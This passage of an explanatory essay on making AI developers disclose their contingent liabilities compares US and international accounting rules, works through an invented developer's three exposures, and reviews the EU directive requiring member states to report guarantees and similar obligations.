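# Mandatory disclosure of AI developers' contingent liabilities

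## What a contingent liability is and what the proposal would change

A contingent liability is a debt that a company or a state will owe only if an uncertain event happens or it loses a dispute. The usual example is a loan guarantee, where the guarantor owes the outstanding balance only if the borrower defaults. Similarly, a manufacturer facing a claim over a faulty product may owe millions or nothing, and it will not know which until a court rules or the parties settle.

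Contingent liabilities are easy to leave out of accounts because no one has yet demanded payment. In 2010 the European Commission proposed that EU member states publish theirs, and the proposal became binding law in 2011. An equivalent rule for AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, would require them to report the liability they can expect from harm their deployed models cause. It would cover accidents, defects and misuse by users, including tail liability, which is liability from very unlikely and very costly events. It would not cover disputes over training data, such as copyright suits.

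### The balance sheet, and an invented developer

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes on a given day. The things it owns, such as cash, data centers and patents, are its assets. The amounts it owes, such as loans, unpaid wages and taxes, are its liabilities. Shareholders' equity, or net assets, is what would remain if the company sold all its assets and paid off all its liabilities. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, gives the relation as a formula in the *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007):

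assets = liabilities + shareholders' equity

A new liability with no matching new asset therefore lowers equity. The income statement covers a period, usually a year or a quarter, and subtracts costs from revenue to give a profit or loss. When a company records a liability for damages on its balance sheet, it also deducts the amount as a cost in the income statement, so profit falls too.

Suppose an AI developer has net assets of $80 billion and faces three exposures. The company and all the figures below are invented.

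| Exposure | What it is | Chance | Size | Chance times size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 routine claims for harm already done | Treated as certain | $5,000 each | $100 million |
| B | One filed lawsuit | 40% chance of losing | Damages of $1 billion to $4 billion | $0.4 billion to $1.6 billion |
| C | A catastrophe caused by a deployed model | 0.5% a year | $400 billion of harm | $2 billion a year |

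Exposure A is predictable. Any single claim might fail or settle for less, but the total for 20,000 similar claims will be close to $100 million. Exposure B is a single event with two possible outcomes. Exposure C will probably never occur in the company's lifetime, but if it does, the harm will be five times the company's value.

### Three places where a risk can appear

A company can put a risk in three different places in its annual report, with very different consequences for the reader.

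Recognition means entering an amount in the balance sheet and the income statement. The amount recognised for a loss not yet paid is an accrual in US accounting and a provision under international standards. If the developer recognises Exposure A, its liabilities rise by $100 million, its net assets fall from $80 billion to $79.9 billion, and its profit before tax falls by $100 million. Every ratio that a lender computes from those totals also changes, whether or not the lender knows about the claims.

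Disclosing a liability in the notes does not change the totals in the financial statements. The notes are explanatory pages that accompany the statements, and auditors check the two together. According to the teaching site AccountingCoach, they contain information about amounts "appearing or not appearing" in the statements. A note on Exposure B could describe the lawsuit and give the range of $1 billion to $4 billion, but the balance sheet would still show the same net assets. A shareholder who wants to know what the company would be worth if it lost has to find the note and subtract the loss from net assets.

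The IFRS Foundation's international accounting standard, *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, defines a contingent liability as "a possible obligation that arises from past events" and that only uncertain later events can confirm. A company does not recognise such an obligation on its balance sheet, but discloses it in the notes to its financial statements unless the chance of having to pay is remote, according to a summary by the accounting network PKF, *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (2017). The Australian standard-setter's *Section 19* also places in the notes obligations that exist but that the company cannot reliably estimate.

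Risk factors are not part of the audited accounts. Under the SEC's Item 105, whose text the National Law Review reprints, a company must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. A factor is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, hold or sell. For Exposure C, the developer might write that misuse of its models could cause severe harm and expose it to litigation. This sentence has some legal weight because a company can face liability for a misleading filing. But it contains no probability or amount, so a reader cannot tell whether the company has in mind a loss of $10 million or the end of the business.

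Strictly speaking, only Exposure A is on the developer's books. Exposure B is in the accounts but not in the totals, and Exposure C is in the annual report but outside the accounts. People who call for AI risk to be "on the books" may want any of these three treatments, but only recognition, the treatment given to Exposure A, changes reported equity and profit.

### What the rule would add

The developer would have to put a figure on all three exposures. For A, and largely for B, this would change little, because ordinary accounting already deals with claims over harm that has happened. Accounts do not normally include a figure for C. The catastrophe has not occurred, so there is no past harm from which an obligation could arise, and the exposure falls outside the accounting definition of a contingent liability. The proposal includes C because it uses the term in its wider, ordinary sense,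 which plainly covers it.

What figure should the developer report for C? The $2 billion in the table is expected harm: the probability of each harmful outcome times the loss it causes to everyone, added up. Expected liability is the part of this that the developer would itself have to pay. If outcome *i* has probability *p*, causes total harm *h* and costs the developer *d* on average in damages, then

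expected harm = Σ *p*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ

expected liability = Σ *p*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ

For Exposure C, *h* is $400 billion, but a company with $80 billion of net assets cannot pay that much. Leaving insurance aside, *d* is therefore at most $80 billion, and expected liability is at most 0.5% of that, or $0.4 billion a year. The other $1.6 billion of expected harm falls on the victims, or on whoever compensates them, and would not appear in the developer's accounts even if the developer reported honestly.

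Changes in the law can lower expected liability further. In February 2026 an Illinois state senator introduced SB 3444, a bill to protect frontier developers from civil liability when people use their models to cause catastrophic harm, such as killing or badly injuring at least 100 people or doing at least $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI publicly backed it, as PPC Land reported in *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. If that shield covered Exposure C, expected liability would drop to zero. A model bill for state legislatures, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would instead make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Expected liability would then return to about $0.4 billion. Expected harm is $2 billion under both bills, unless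 the prospect of paying makes the developer more careful. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurance plans also stop tracking risk accurately if companies are not liable for the harm they cause.

Some evidence suggests that this gap already shapes what companies report. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the SEC filings the companies involved made before and after each one. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Their explanation is that harm spread over the whole public rarely gives any one person a claim against the company, so it does not become a financial risk for the company. This is a reasonable inference, but they observed only disclosures, not costs.

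A second difficulty with C is that its expected liability makes it look like a moderate lawsuit. At $0.4 billion, that liability is no larger than the low end of Exposure B, yet B would cost the developer at most 5% of its net assets and C would bankrupt it. A rule meant to reveal tail liability would therefore have to require developers to disclose the probability and the size of the loss separately, rather than only their product.

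### Whether any jurisdiction has such a rule

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have a disclosure rule specifically for AI developers' contingent liabilities. General accounting rules apply to AI developers, but they classify losses by likelihood and leave out the unlikely ones. Laws written for AI mostly cover the dangers of models and the precautions against them, not the money developers might owe.

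The United States has no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to Merken and Scarcella's (2026) Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. The SEC does, however, require public companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days, including its likely effect on their finances. This rule is similar in content to the proposal, but it covers only cybersecurity and applies only after an incident has happened. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess certain grave risks, including loss of control over a model and help with bioweapons. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) pointed out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that SB 53 does not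 focus on making companies pay for harm, unlike SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

Newer initiatives cover the same subjects. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, commits them to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill two US House members introduced in July 2026, would make audits and transparency reports mandatory for large developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Washington Examiner).

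*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) probably contains the most similar proposal. It would have companies report material AI incidents promptly on Form 8-K, the SEC form for important events between regular reports, and discuss their AI governance and risk management every year. This would bring AI into securities filings systematically, but a company could meet both requirements without estimating a future liability. The SEC has declined to adopt disclosure rules specific to AI and relies on the general test of materiality.

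Bills on liability, by contrast, would create potential debts without requiring developers to disclose them. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would expose every frontier developer to an enormous potential debt, but it would not require developers to estimate that debt, report it or set aside money to cover it.

### Four conditions for the rule to work

The rule relies on several steps to get from a harmful model to a safer one. If any step failed, the risk would stay hidden or the report would have no effect.

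A harm creates a liability for the developer only if it becomes a legal debt, which is far from assured. Courts have set few precedents on who pays for damage done by AI agents that go out of control, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, and both the developer and the customer who deploys a model shape its behavior. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Where the law creates no debt, the correct figure for expected liability is zero, however great the harm.

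The developer must be able to estimate the debt. Exposure A is easy to estimate. For B, the developer's lawyers can form a view of the odds and the range of damages, though they will not want to publish it while the case is running. For C, the 0.5% probability is an assumption of the example. A real developer would have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it, and if the true figure were 0.05%, expected liability would be a tenth as large. According to the Australian standard, a company should be able to estimate its obligations reliably "except in extremely rare cases", and a catastrophe of this sort may well be one of them.

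The rule must name the harms it covers and require the developer to estimate the amounts. Under a general duty to discuss risks, the developer could comply by repeating the sentence about misuse and litigation quoted for Exposure C above, and a new liability law would not by itself make the developer change it.

Finally, someone must act on the reported figure, for example a lender who charges the developer more because of Exposure C, or an insurer who refuses to cover that exposure until the developer adds safeguards. Allmendinger and colleagues mention several companies that changed course after an incident. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. In these cases the pressure came from regulators, courts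 or the press, not from the companies' own disclosures.

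## What the European Union required of its member states

### From the debt crisis to the directive

The EU rule grew out of a debt crisis in which governments turned out to owe more than they had reported. In October 2009 Greece's newly elected government announced that the year's budget deficit would be about 12.5% of GDP, compared with the 3.7% Greece had given that spring. The revision concerned ordinary spending and revenue, not contingent liabilities, but it showed that the EU could not rely on its members' figures. Contingent liabilities caused more trouble in Ireland, which guaranteed its banks' debts in September 2008 and then had to rescue the banks with public money.

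On 29 September 2010 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published its *Proposal for a Council Directive on requirements for budgetary frameworks* (COM(2010) 523), one of six texts meant to tighten the EU's budget rules. Under Article 13(3) of the draft, member states would have had to publish information on large contingent liabilities, including their "extent and likelihood and potential due date of expenditure". According to the European Parliament's *Economic governance* (2010), the Commission made no impact assessment for the proposal, so there was no official forecast of what the reporting would achieve.

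The Commission proposed that member states publish information on their contingent liabilities, but the power to adopt the rule lay with the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the national governments that would have to do the reporting. The Council weakened this passage and adopted the directive on 8 November 2011. Article 14(3) of *Council Directive 2011/85/EU* (2011) requires states to publish information on contingent liabilities that could weigh heavily on their budgets, such as guarantees, non-performing loans and the liabilities of public corporations, "including the extent thereof". Likelihood and due date remain only in recital 26, part of the preamble, where they apply "where appropriate". A recital helps courts interpret a law but is not binding by itself. Under the same recital, states should take account of "market sensitivities", presumably because investors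 might react badly to a government that published the odds of its own banks failing.

Recital 26 also defines contingent liabilities a little more broadly than IAS 37 does for companies, because it does not require a possible obligation to arise from past events. Read literally, the definition could include the cost of a catastrophe that has not happened yet, like the invented AI developer's Exposure C, but in practice the reporting is much narrower.

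Member states had until 31 December 2013 to write the directive into national law. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, worked out the details with them in 2012 and issued the reporting forms in July 2013. It collected the first figures in December 2014 and published them on 10 February 2015. Until then it had collected only partial and mostly unpublished data on guarantees and public-private partnerships, according to the European Commission's *Implicit liabilities with potential impact on public budgets* (2015).

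The directive did not cover "unfunded liabilities", such as pensions that a state has promised without setting money aside. As the European Commission explains, states report these under the EU's separate rules on national accounts. They send Eurostat a table of pension liabilities every three years, and the first compulsory one was due at the end of 2017.

*Council Directive (EU) 2024/1265 of 29 April 2024 amending Directive 2011/85/EU* (Council of the European Union, 2024) later added a duty to publish information on "disaster and climate-related contingent liabilities to the extent possible". The published information should also take account, to the extent possible, of what past disasters cost the budget. Member states had until the end of 2025 to comply, and the European Commission (2025) described national efforts that were still under way in April 2025.

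### What states report, and at what value

Eurostat turned Article 14(3) into four items.

| Item | What it is | Value reported |
|---|---|---|
| Government guarantees | Promises to repay a lender if a borrower outside government defaults | The full amount of debt guaranteed |
| Off-balance-sheet public-private partnerships | Long contracts under which a company builds and runs an asset such as a motorway for the state, and which the state keeps out of its accounts | The original capital value, less depreciation |
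| Non-performing loans | Loans made by the state on which payments are usually at least 90 days late | The full amount of the loans |
| Liabilities of public corporations | Debts of companies that the state controls but that operate in the market | Everything the company owes, without deducting what it owns |

Each country's statistical authority sends its figures to Eurostat by 31 December of the following year, and Eurostat publishes them about a month later. Member states also publish their own figures. Statistics Finland's *Contingent liabilities of the general government* (2025), for example, has a table for each of the four items and a fifth on the state's shareholdings in companies. Eurostat checks the arithmetic and compares the figures with other government data, although it has little to compare some of them with, according to Eurostat (2026).

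These values show the most a state could lose on its guarantees, not what it is likely to lose. Statistics Netherlands' *Government; debt guarantees, off-balance PPP, non-performing loans* puts Dutch guarantees at €347.5 billion at the end of 2024. If borrowers defaulted on 0.1% of that debt each year and the state recovered nothing, it would lose about €0.35 billion a year. If they defaulted on 1%, it would lose about €3.5 billion a year. The published total would be the same in both cases.

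Governments can produce a better figure for what Eurostat calls standardised guarantees, which they issue in large numbers and on similar terms, for instance on student loans or mortgages. They can estimate how many students will default, though not which ones, and the national accounts treat the resulting provision as an actual liability. The invented developer would handle Exposure A, its routine claims, in the same way. All other guarantees are one-off, which by Eurostat's definition means that the guarantor cannot reliably estimate the risk of having to pay, so the state publishes the amount guaranteed instead of an expected loss. In the first data, one-off guarantees accounted for 18.0 percentage points of Germany's total of 18.2% of GDP and all of Austria's 35.0%.

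The figures for public corporations are even further from an expected loss. Greece's was the highest in the EU in 2022, at 144.1% of GDP. According to Eurostat's *Contingent liabilities and non-performing loans* (2024), most of this was the debt of four large banks, which counts in full because the national accounts treat the state as controlling them. The state's stake in two of them was below 10%. Much of what a bank owes is deposits, backed by loans and other assets that the data leave out. The items also overlap, so Eurostat warns that adding them together could overstate the risk. For example, if a government guarantees the debt of a railway company it controls, that debt appears under both guarantees and public corporations.

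None of the four items counts towards official government debt, the figure that EU rules compare with a limit of 60% of GDP. If a borrower defaults and the lender calls on the guarantee, the debt moves onto the government's books. Until then, it is reported in a separate table, which is closer to note disclosure than to recognition in accounting terms.

### What the figures revealed

*Eurostat data collection on contingent liabilities and potential obligations* (Szczesna-Rundberg, 2015) lists the first results for all 28 member states at the time. Guarantees ranged from 0.03% of GDP in Slovakia to 35% in Austria. The 2024 figures come from The Brussels Times' *Government guarantees hit record highs in Netherlands, Finland* (2026), which reports Eurostat's latest release.

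| Country and item | First published figure (share of GDP) | Later figure (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, guarantees | 35.0% (2013) | 15.2% (2022) |
| Ireland, guarantees | 32.1% (2013) | 1% or less (2024) |
| Finland, guarantees | 24.1% (2013) | 17.0% (2024) |
| Netherlands, guarantees | 7.2% (2013) | 31.0% (2024) |
| Italy, guarantees | 6.1% (2013) | 14.6% (2024) |
| Germany, public corporations | 126.3% (2012) | 84.4% (2024) |
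| Greece, public corporations | 6.8% (2013) | 144.1% (2022) |
| Luxembourg, public corporations | 1.6% (2013) | 65.0% (2024) |

Some of these changes reflect real changes in risk. Ireland's guarantees seem to have fallen mainly because those from the banking crisis expired. Italy's rose because the government guaranteed many business loans during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The largest increases, however, probably reflect changes in reporting more than growth in guarantees. Dutch guarantees appear to have more than quadrupled, but Statistics Netherlands now puts them at 44.3% of GDP for 2010 and 43.6% for 2015. By those estimates, the first published figure included only about a sixth of the true amount, and Dutch guarantees have since fallen as a share of GDP, contrary to what the newspaper's headline suggests. The likely explanation is a fund that guarantees social housing loans, which Dutch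 taxpayers had backed all along. The statisticians later reclassified the fund as part of central government, which added its guarantees to the total.

Greece and Luxembourg are probably similar cases. The European Commission reported that in the first round both gave partial figures or none for the financial institutions they controlled, as did Belgium, Spain and Cyprus. Published figures for Greece's public-private partnerships also differed, from 6.58% of GDP in Szczesna-Rundberg's February 2015 slides to 0.01% in the Commission's report four months later. By 2024 Eurostat described the data as mostly complete. This took close to a decade, even though national statistical offices were counting contracts that their own governments had signed.

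### Whether publication changed borrowing costs or policy

No study appears to isolate the effect of the 2011 rule on governments' borrowing costs. Metz (2024), in *New fiscal transparency index and public debt borrowing costs*, examines how fiscal transparency in general relates to interest rates on government bonds. Even a clear link would not establish the rule's effect, because governments that report openly on their whole budgets probably differ from others in many ways that also matter to lenders.

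The fall in guarantees after 2015 is also weak evidence. It was largest in countries such as Ireland and Austria, which had taken on unusually large amounts during the banking crisis and would have reduced them anyway. During the pandemic, governments issued new guarantees on a large scale, though they knew that Eurostat would publish the totals. That may well have been the right policy, but it suggests that publication does little to constrain a government that wants to give a guarantee.

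Keeping guarantees out of official debt gives governments an incentive to use them. A state's official debt rises if it borrows €10 billion to lend to a bank, but not if it guarantees €10 billion of the bank's own borrowing. Singh, Gomez and Sosvilla found support for an earlier claim that, during the sovereign debt crisis, governments used complex financial operations to shift their help for banks towards contingent guarantees. Most of this took place before the directive's first figures appeared, but Eurostat had been collecting data on guarantees to the financial sector twice a year since October 2009, and published them for each country. Disclosure in a separate table evidently did not remove the advantage of keeping guarantees out of the main total.

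Eurostat names the Commission as the main user of the data, for its supervision of national budgets. The Portuguese Public Finance Council (2025), an independent budget watchdog, also uses them to compare Portugal with other EU countries. It finds that Portugal's exposure is among the lowest, excluding financial entities owned by central government, but that Portugal has the highest relative weight of public-private partnerships. A finance minister could act on such a comparison, but it is an open question whether any has done so because of the EU rule.

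### What contingent liabilities have cost states

The best evidence on how often these debts fall due comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *The Fiscal Costs of Contingent Liabilities* (Bova, Ruiz-Arranz and colleagues, 2016) documents more than 200 episodes in 80 countries between 1990 and 2014 in which a government had to pay. They include bank rescues, bailouts of local governments and state-owned companies, lost legal cases and failed public-private partnerships.

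The average episode cost about 6% of GDP, and some major bank rescues cost as much as 40%. As the researchers explained on VoxEU, an average country had one episode every 12 years. This gives an expected cost by the same method as for the invented developer:

1/12 per year × 6% of GDP ≈ 0.5% of GDP per year

In Brazil an episode occurred every five or six years and cost 8.3% of GDP on average, or about 1.5% a year. VoxEU also puts the average stock of explicit contingent liabilities in the EU at about 50% of GDP, roughly a hundred times the expected annual cost for an average country in the dataset. The comparison is rough, since the countries differ and the EU figure includes the debts of public corporations, but it gives an idea of how much face value can exceed expected loss.

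The average also doesn't show that the episodes tend to come at the same time, during recessions and banking crises, when tax revenue is already falling. Government debt rose by about 15% of GDP around an episode and stayed at the higher level. A treasury that set aside 0.5% of GDP every year would cover the cost in the long run, but it could easily run out of money in a bad year.

The dataset contains only liabilities that fell due, so it cannot show what share of all guarantees ended in a payment, a limit that matters for any disclosure rule. Countries with strong public institutions faced costs about 30% lower than average, but this is a correlation, and these countries do other things well besides disclosure.

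The EU rule omits some liabilities that have proved costly to governments. According to the IMF (2016), most shocks to government budgets other than economic downturns came from implicit contingent liabilities. These are debts that a government has no legal duty to pay but takes on under political or moral pressure, as when it rescues a bank that it never guaranteed. Article 14(3) covers some of them through the debts of public corporations, but it does not cover private banks. The IMF also appears to put the average cost of legal claims against governments at about 8% of GDP, more than the average for all episodes, yet none of Eurostat's four items covers lawsuits. Natural disasters cost less on average, about 1.5% of GDP, though New Zealand's Canterbury earthquake in 2010 cost about 5%.

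### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

When a government guarantees a €1 billion loan, it signs a contract that identifies the borrower, sets the end date and limits its loss to the €1 billion plus any interest it has covered. An AI developer's liability for harm from its deployed models arises mostly in tort law, which lets people sue over an injury even if they had no contract with whoever caused it. The developer does not know in advance whom its models might injure, and the claims have no upper limit unless a legislature sets one. For Exposure C, the only firm limit is the developer's net assets, beyond which the state may become the payer of last resort.

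The most practical feature of the EU rule is that Eurostat can ask for face values without anyone agreeing on probabilities, because each guarantee has an amount written into it. This works less well for Exposure C, which has no face value. The developer would have to imagine a particular catastrophe and estimate the damage, and it could report a small exposure by imagining a mild one.

Some of a developer's exposure resembles a guarantee. If the developer promises to compensate a business customer for third-party claims up to a stated cap, it can report the cap. Lawsuits already filed are harder to report, because the sum demanded resembles a face value but plaintiffs have an incentive to ask for too much. The Portuguese Public Finance Council still reports a figure for such disputes. It counts €1,754 million in litigation and requests for financial rebalancing under public-private partnerships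 as of October 2025, and lists them among the significant risks to the budget. A developer could report Exposure B, its single large lawsuit, in much the same way.

The clustering in the IMF data probably applies to AI developers too. The cost of a student loan guarantee scheme is predictable as long as students default for unrelated reasons, but in a recession many default for the same reason. Millions of people may use the same AI model, so a single flaw could produce thousands of claims in the same month. A developer's loss record from quiet years would then be a poor guide to the total. The developer would do better to report how many of its exposures depend on the same model, although no EU government has to report comparable links among its guarantees.

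The European experience also suggests that a disclosure rule should allow time for full coverage but define its terms strictly. The early Dutch figure was far too low because of where statisticians drew the boundary of government, and a common reporting form made it possible to correct the series back to 2010. AI companies would face a similar question about whether to include the liabilities of subsidiaries and of partners that sell their models. An EU-style rule for AI would need to settle this before the first report, because a company can move a liability into another legal entity more freely than a government can.

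The European precedent is discouraging for the first section's proposal that AI developers disclose the likelihood and size of a tail liability separately. The Commission asked states for both in 2010, but the Council kept only the requirement to disclose size. This was for loans to known borrowers, where lenders have decades of data on defaults. Even so, the Portuguese Public Finance Council (2025) notes that the probability, extent and timing of such liabilities are difficult to estimate. The first section's proposal would therefore require more of AI developers than European governments were willing to require of themselves.

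The part of the EU system most like Exposure C deals with disasters, where there is often no contract, no ceiling and little agreement on the odds. Eurostat's guarantee data expressly exclude state guarantees for events that are very hard to insure commercially, such as earthquakes and large floods, and Statistics Netherlands adds nuclear accidents to the list. The 2024 amendment begins to address disasters, but a government that finds the estimate too difficult can still say that it published what was possible, and an AI developer under the same wording could say so every year.

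## Why current accounting leaves unlikely losses out

Companies already follow detailed rules on uncertain debts. The US rule is ASC 450-20, part of the Accounting Standards Codification of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets US accounting standards. It has changed little since FASB issued it as Statement No. 5 in March 1975. Listed companies in the EU and many other countries follow the international standard IAS 37. Under both standards, the hypothetical developer leaves Exposure C, the catastrophe, out of its accounts entirely.

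Both standards exclude C partly because its probability is low. They would also exclude it if it were almost certain to happen next year, because no harm has happened yet.

### The US rule, step by step

A company applying ASC 450-20 first determines which financial year a loss belongs to. Suppose its year ends on 31 December and one of its models injures someone on 20 December. If the company learns of the injury in February, before it has issued its accounts, the loss still belongs to the old year because the injury happened then. A loss from an injury on 10 January would belong to the new year. The original Statement No. 5, which the US audit regulator excerpts in PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* (1975), rules out accruing the January loss in the old year's accounts, although the company may have to describe the injury in a note so that those accounts are not misleading.

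The company then judges how likely later events, such as a verdict, are to confirm the loss. A loss is probable if those events are likely, remote if the chance of them is slight, and reasonably possible if the chance is in between. FASB attached no percentages to these words. According to Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, a guide to the rule, accountants in practice take "probable" to mean at least 70% and "remote" to mean 10% or less. A 15% risk and a 65% risk are therefore both reasonably possible and get the same treatment.

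A company accrues a loss only if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. The estimate can be a range. If one figure in the range is a better estimate than the others, the company accrues that figure, and otherwise it accrues the minimum. In one of FASB's examples, a company has lost a trial and expects to pay between $3 million and $9 million, with no amount more likely than another. It accrues $3 million and discloses that it could lose up to $6 million more. FASB chose the minimum because the final loss is unlikely to be smaller. However, if every amount in the range is equally likely, the average loss is $6 million, twice the accrual.

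A company must describe a loss in a note if the loss is reasonably possible but not probable, or probable but impossible to estimate. The note must give the possible loss or range of loss, or state that the company cannot estimate it, so a company can comply without publishing a number. The company does not have to report a remote loss unless omitting it would make the accounts misleading.

Companies have a lot of room for judgment in deciding whether to accrue a loss from a lawsuit. A company does not have to accrue a loss merely because someone has sued it. Even if it has lost in court, it does not have to accrue one if it has strong enough grounds for an appeal. But a company that offers $10 million to settle has shown that it is willing to pay that much, and it must normally accrue at least that amount.

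In another FASB example, a competitor sues a company for $200 million over a patent. The company has offered $5 million, the competitor has asked for $35 million, and the company expects to pay between $10 million and $35 million. It accrues $10 million and discloses a possible further loss of $25 million in its note. FASB's model note does not mention the $200 million. Leaving this figure out is sensible, but readers then depend entirely on the company's own view of the case.

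That view is often optimistic. An accrual lowers profit, and the other side in a dispute may learn from it how much the company expects to pay. In a 2004 speech that Deloitte quotes, Scott Taub, then deputy chief accountant at the SEC, found it "somewhat surprising" how often companies recorded a loss of zero until they announced a large settlement.

An unasserted claim is one that an injured party could bring but has not yet brought. If no potential claimant has shown awareness of such a claim, the company must first judge whether someone will probably bring it. If not, the company neither accrues nor discloses anything. If so, it judges its chances of losing as it would for a filed lawsuit. Statement No. 5 contrasts an accident, which "predictably engenders claims for redress", with patent infringement that the patent's owner has not noticed.

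Some harm from AI models will go unnoticed, like the infringement. If an employer rejects a job applicant because a model misread her CV, she may never learn that a model was involved. A developer that later discovers the fault can reasonably conclude that she probably won't sue, and leave the matter out of its accounts. The rule therefore leads to less disclosure of harm that is hard for victims to trace.

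### How the international standard differs

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the standards that most countries outside the United States use. Its *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37) requires a company to recognise a provision if it has a present obligation from a past event, will probably have to pay, and can reliably estimate the amount. "Probably" here means more likely than not, so a company with a 60% chance of losing a case would normally recognise a provision under IAS 37 but not under the US rule.

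The obligation must also exist independently of what the company does next. A company that has unlawfully polluted a river must record a provision for the cleanup, because nothing it does now will undo the damage. It does not record one for smoke filters that its factory will need next year, because it could change how the factory operates instead.

For large groups of similar obligations, IAS 37 uses expected value. Suppose a manufacturer has sold goods under warranty. Repairs would cost 1 million if all of them had minor defects and 4 million if all had major ones. It expects 75% to have no defects, 20% minor ones and 5% major ones, so it recognises:

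75% × 0 + 20% × 1 million + 5% × 4 million = 400,000

Any single product will probably never need a repair, but the manufacturer judges the likelihood of having to pay for repairs across the whole group. For a single obligation, such as one lawsuit, the most likely outcome may be the best estimate, although the company must use a higher figure if most of the other possible outcomes would cost more. If every amount in a range is equally likely, the company uses the midpoint. The company in FASB's example would therefore recognise $6 million under IAS 37, compared with $3 million under the US rule.

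IAS 37 also contains an exemption that ASC 450-20 lacks. In extremely rare cases, a company may leave information out of its notes if disclosing it would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute. It must still describe the general nature of the dispute and explain why it has withheld the rest. An AI developer would be most tempted to use this exemption in its largest lawsuit, the one shareholders most need to know about.

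The IASB is revising IAS 37, but the revision would not bring Exposure C into the accounts because it does not address the more-likely-than-not test. The November 2024 draft covers when a company has a present obligation, which costs it counts, and what interest rate it uses to convert future payments into today's money (IASB, *Plan for completing redeliberations*, 2026). The board was still working through the draft on 18 November 2026, when all 13 members provisionally agreed on the treatment of levies and on how companies would switch to the new rules (IASB, 2026).

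The decision on levies could matter to AI developers if a government financed a catastrophe fund with a levy on deployed models. A company would recognise a levy once it had carried out the activity the levy applies to, so developers would have to record what they owed the fund, even though they recorded nothing for the catastrophe itself.

In 2005 the board proposed a much bigger change, which would have dropped the probability test and reflected uncertainty in the amount of a liability instead. This would probably have put lawsuits like Exposure B on the balance sheet at close to their expected cost, but the board never completed the project.

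### The three exposures

The 20,000 routine claims in **Exposure A** concern harm that has already happened, and the developer can predict their total. It recognises $100 million under both standards. That amount includes claims that injured people have not yet filed but probably will.

Some companies with asbestos liabilities have decades of settlement records and accrue for the next 20 years of claims, but not for later ones, which they consider impossible to estimate. An AI developer has a much shorter record, so it could probably justify accruing for only a few years of claims.

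If the developer expects another 20,000 claims next year for harm its models have not yet done, it recognises no liability for them. FASB gives the example of a company with a fleet of vehicles. The company may know from experience roughly what its drivers' accidents will cost next year, but it cannot accrue that cost until the accidents happen.

**Exposure B** is the large lawsuit, which the developer has a 40% chance of losing. That makes the loss reasonably possible under US rules and less likely than not under IAS 37, so the developer recognises nothing under either standard and describes the case in a note. The table shows what would happen at other odds. It assumes that if the developer loses, every amount of damages between $1 billion and $4 billion is equally likely, and it uses the 70% and 10% thresholds from US practice.

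| Chance of losing | Expected loss | Accrual under ASC 450-20 | Provision under IAS 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.125 billion | None, and no note | None, and no note |
| 40% | $1 billion | None, but a note | None, but a note |
| 60% | $1.5 billion | None, but a note | $2.5 billion |
| 75% | $1.875 billion | $1 billion, and a note on up to $3 billion more | $2.5 billion |

The balance sheet does not show the expected loss in any of these cases. Under IAS 37, a rise in the probability of loss from 40% to 60% increases the expected loss by half but raises the provision from nothing to $2.5 billion. A developer whose lawyers estimate a probability close to a threshold has a strong incentive to choose a figure below it.

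**Exposure C.** The catastrophe fails the timing test under both standards and, at a probability of 0.5% a year, would also count as remote. US rules don't require a note either, because ASC 450-20 exempts uninsured and underinsured risks from disclosure. The rules don't discourage a voluntary note, but a developer that published one would look riskier than competitors that didn't.

US guidance allows a company to accrue a loss if it finds a safety hazard in toys or drugs it has already sold and considers it probable that it has incurred a liability. A developer that discovers a released model has been giving out dangerous drug doses could be in that position, because some users have probably followed the advice. A developer that discovers its model could help someone build a weapon is not in that position unless someone has probably used it to build one.

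If the catastrophe did occur, the loss would enter the accounts all at once. Accounting standards require a company to record what it owes even if it can't pay, so a developer with net assets of $80 billion that expected courts to hold it liable for the full $400 billion would report net liabilities of $320 billion. US rules might delay part of this, because a developer that could estimate its loss only as a wide range would accrue the minimum. Shareholders and lenders could still first see C on the balance sheet in the same accounts that showed the company to be insolvent.

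### The case against recording future catastrophes

FASB's rule ended two practices. Before 1975, many companies without insurance against fire or explosion deducted a regular amount from profit, as if they were paying a premium, and built up a reserve for later losses. According to the SEC's *Accounting Series Release No. 134* (1973), a number of property insurers had started in the previous two years to deduct part of the major losses they expected in future periods. They argued that every year's premiums include an amount for rare disasters, so every year's accounts should include part of the cost.

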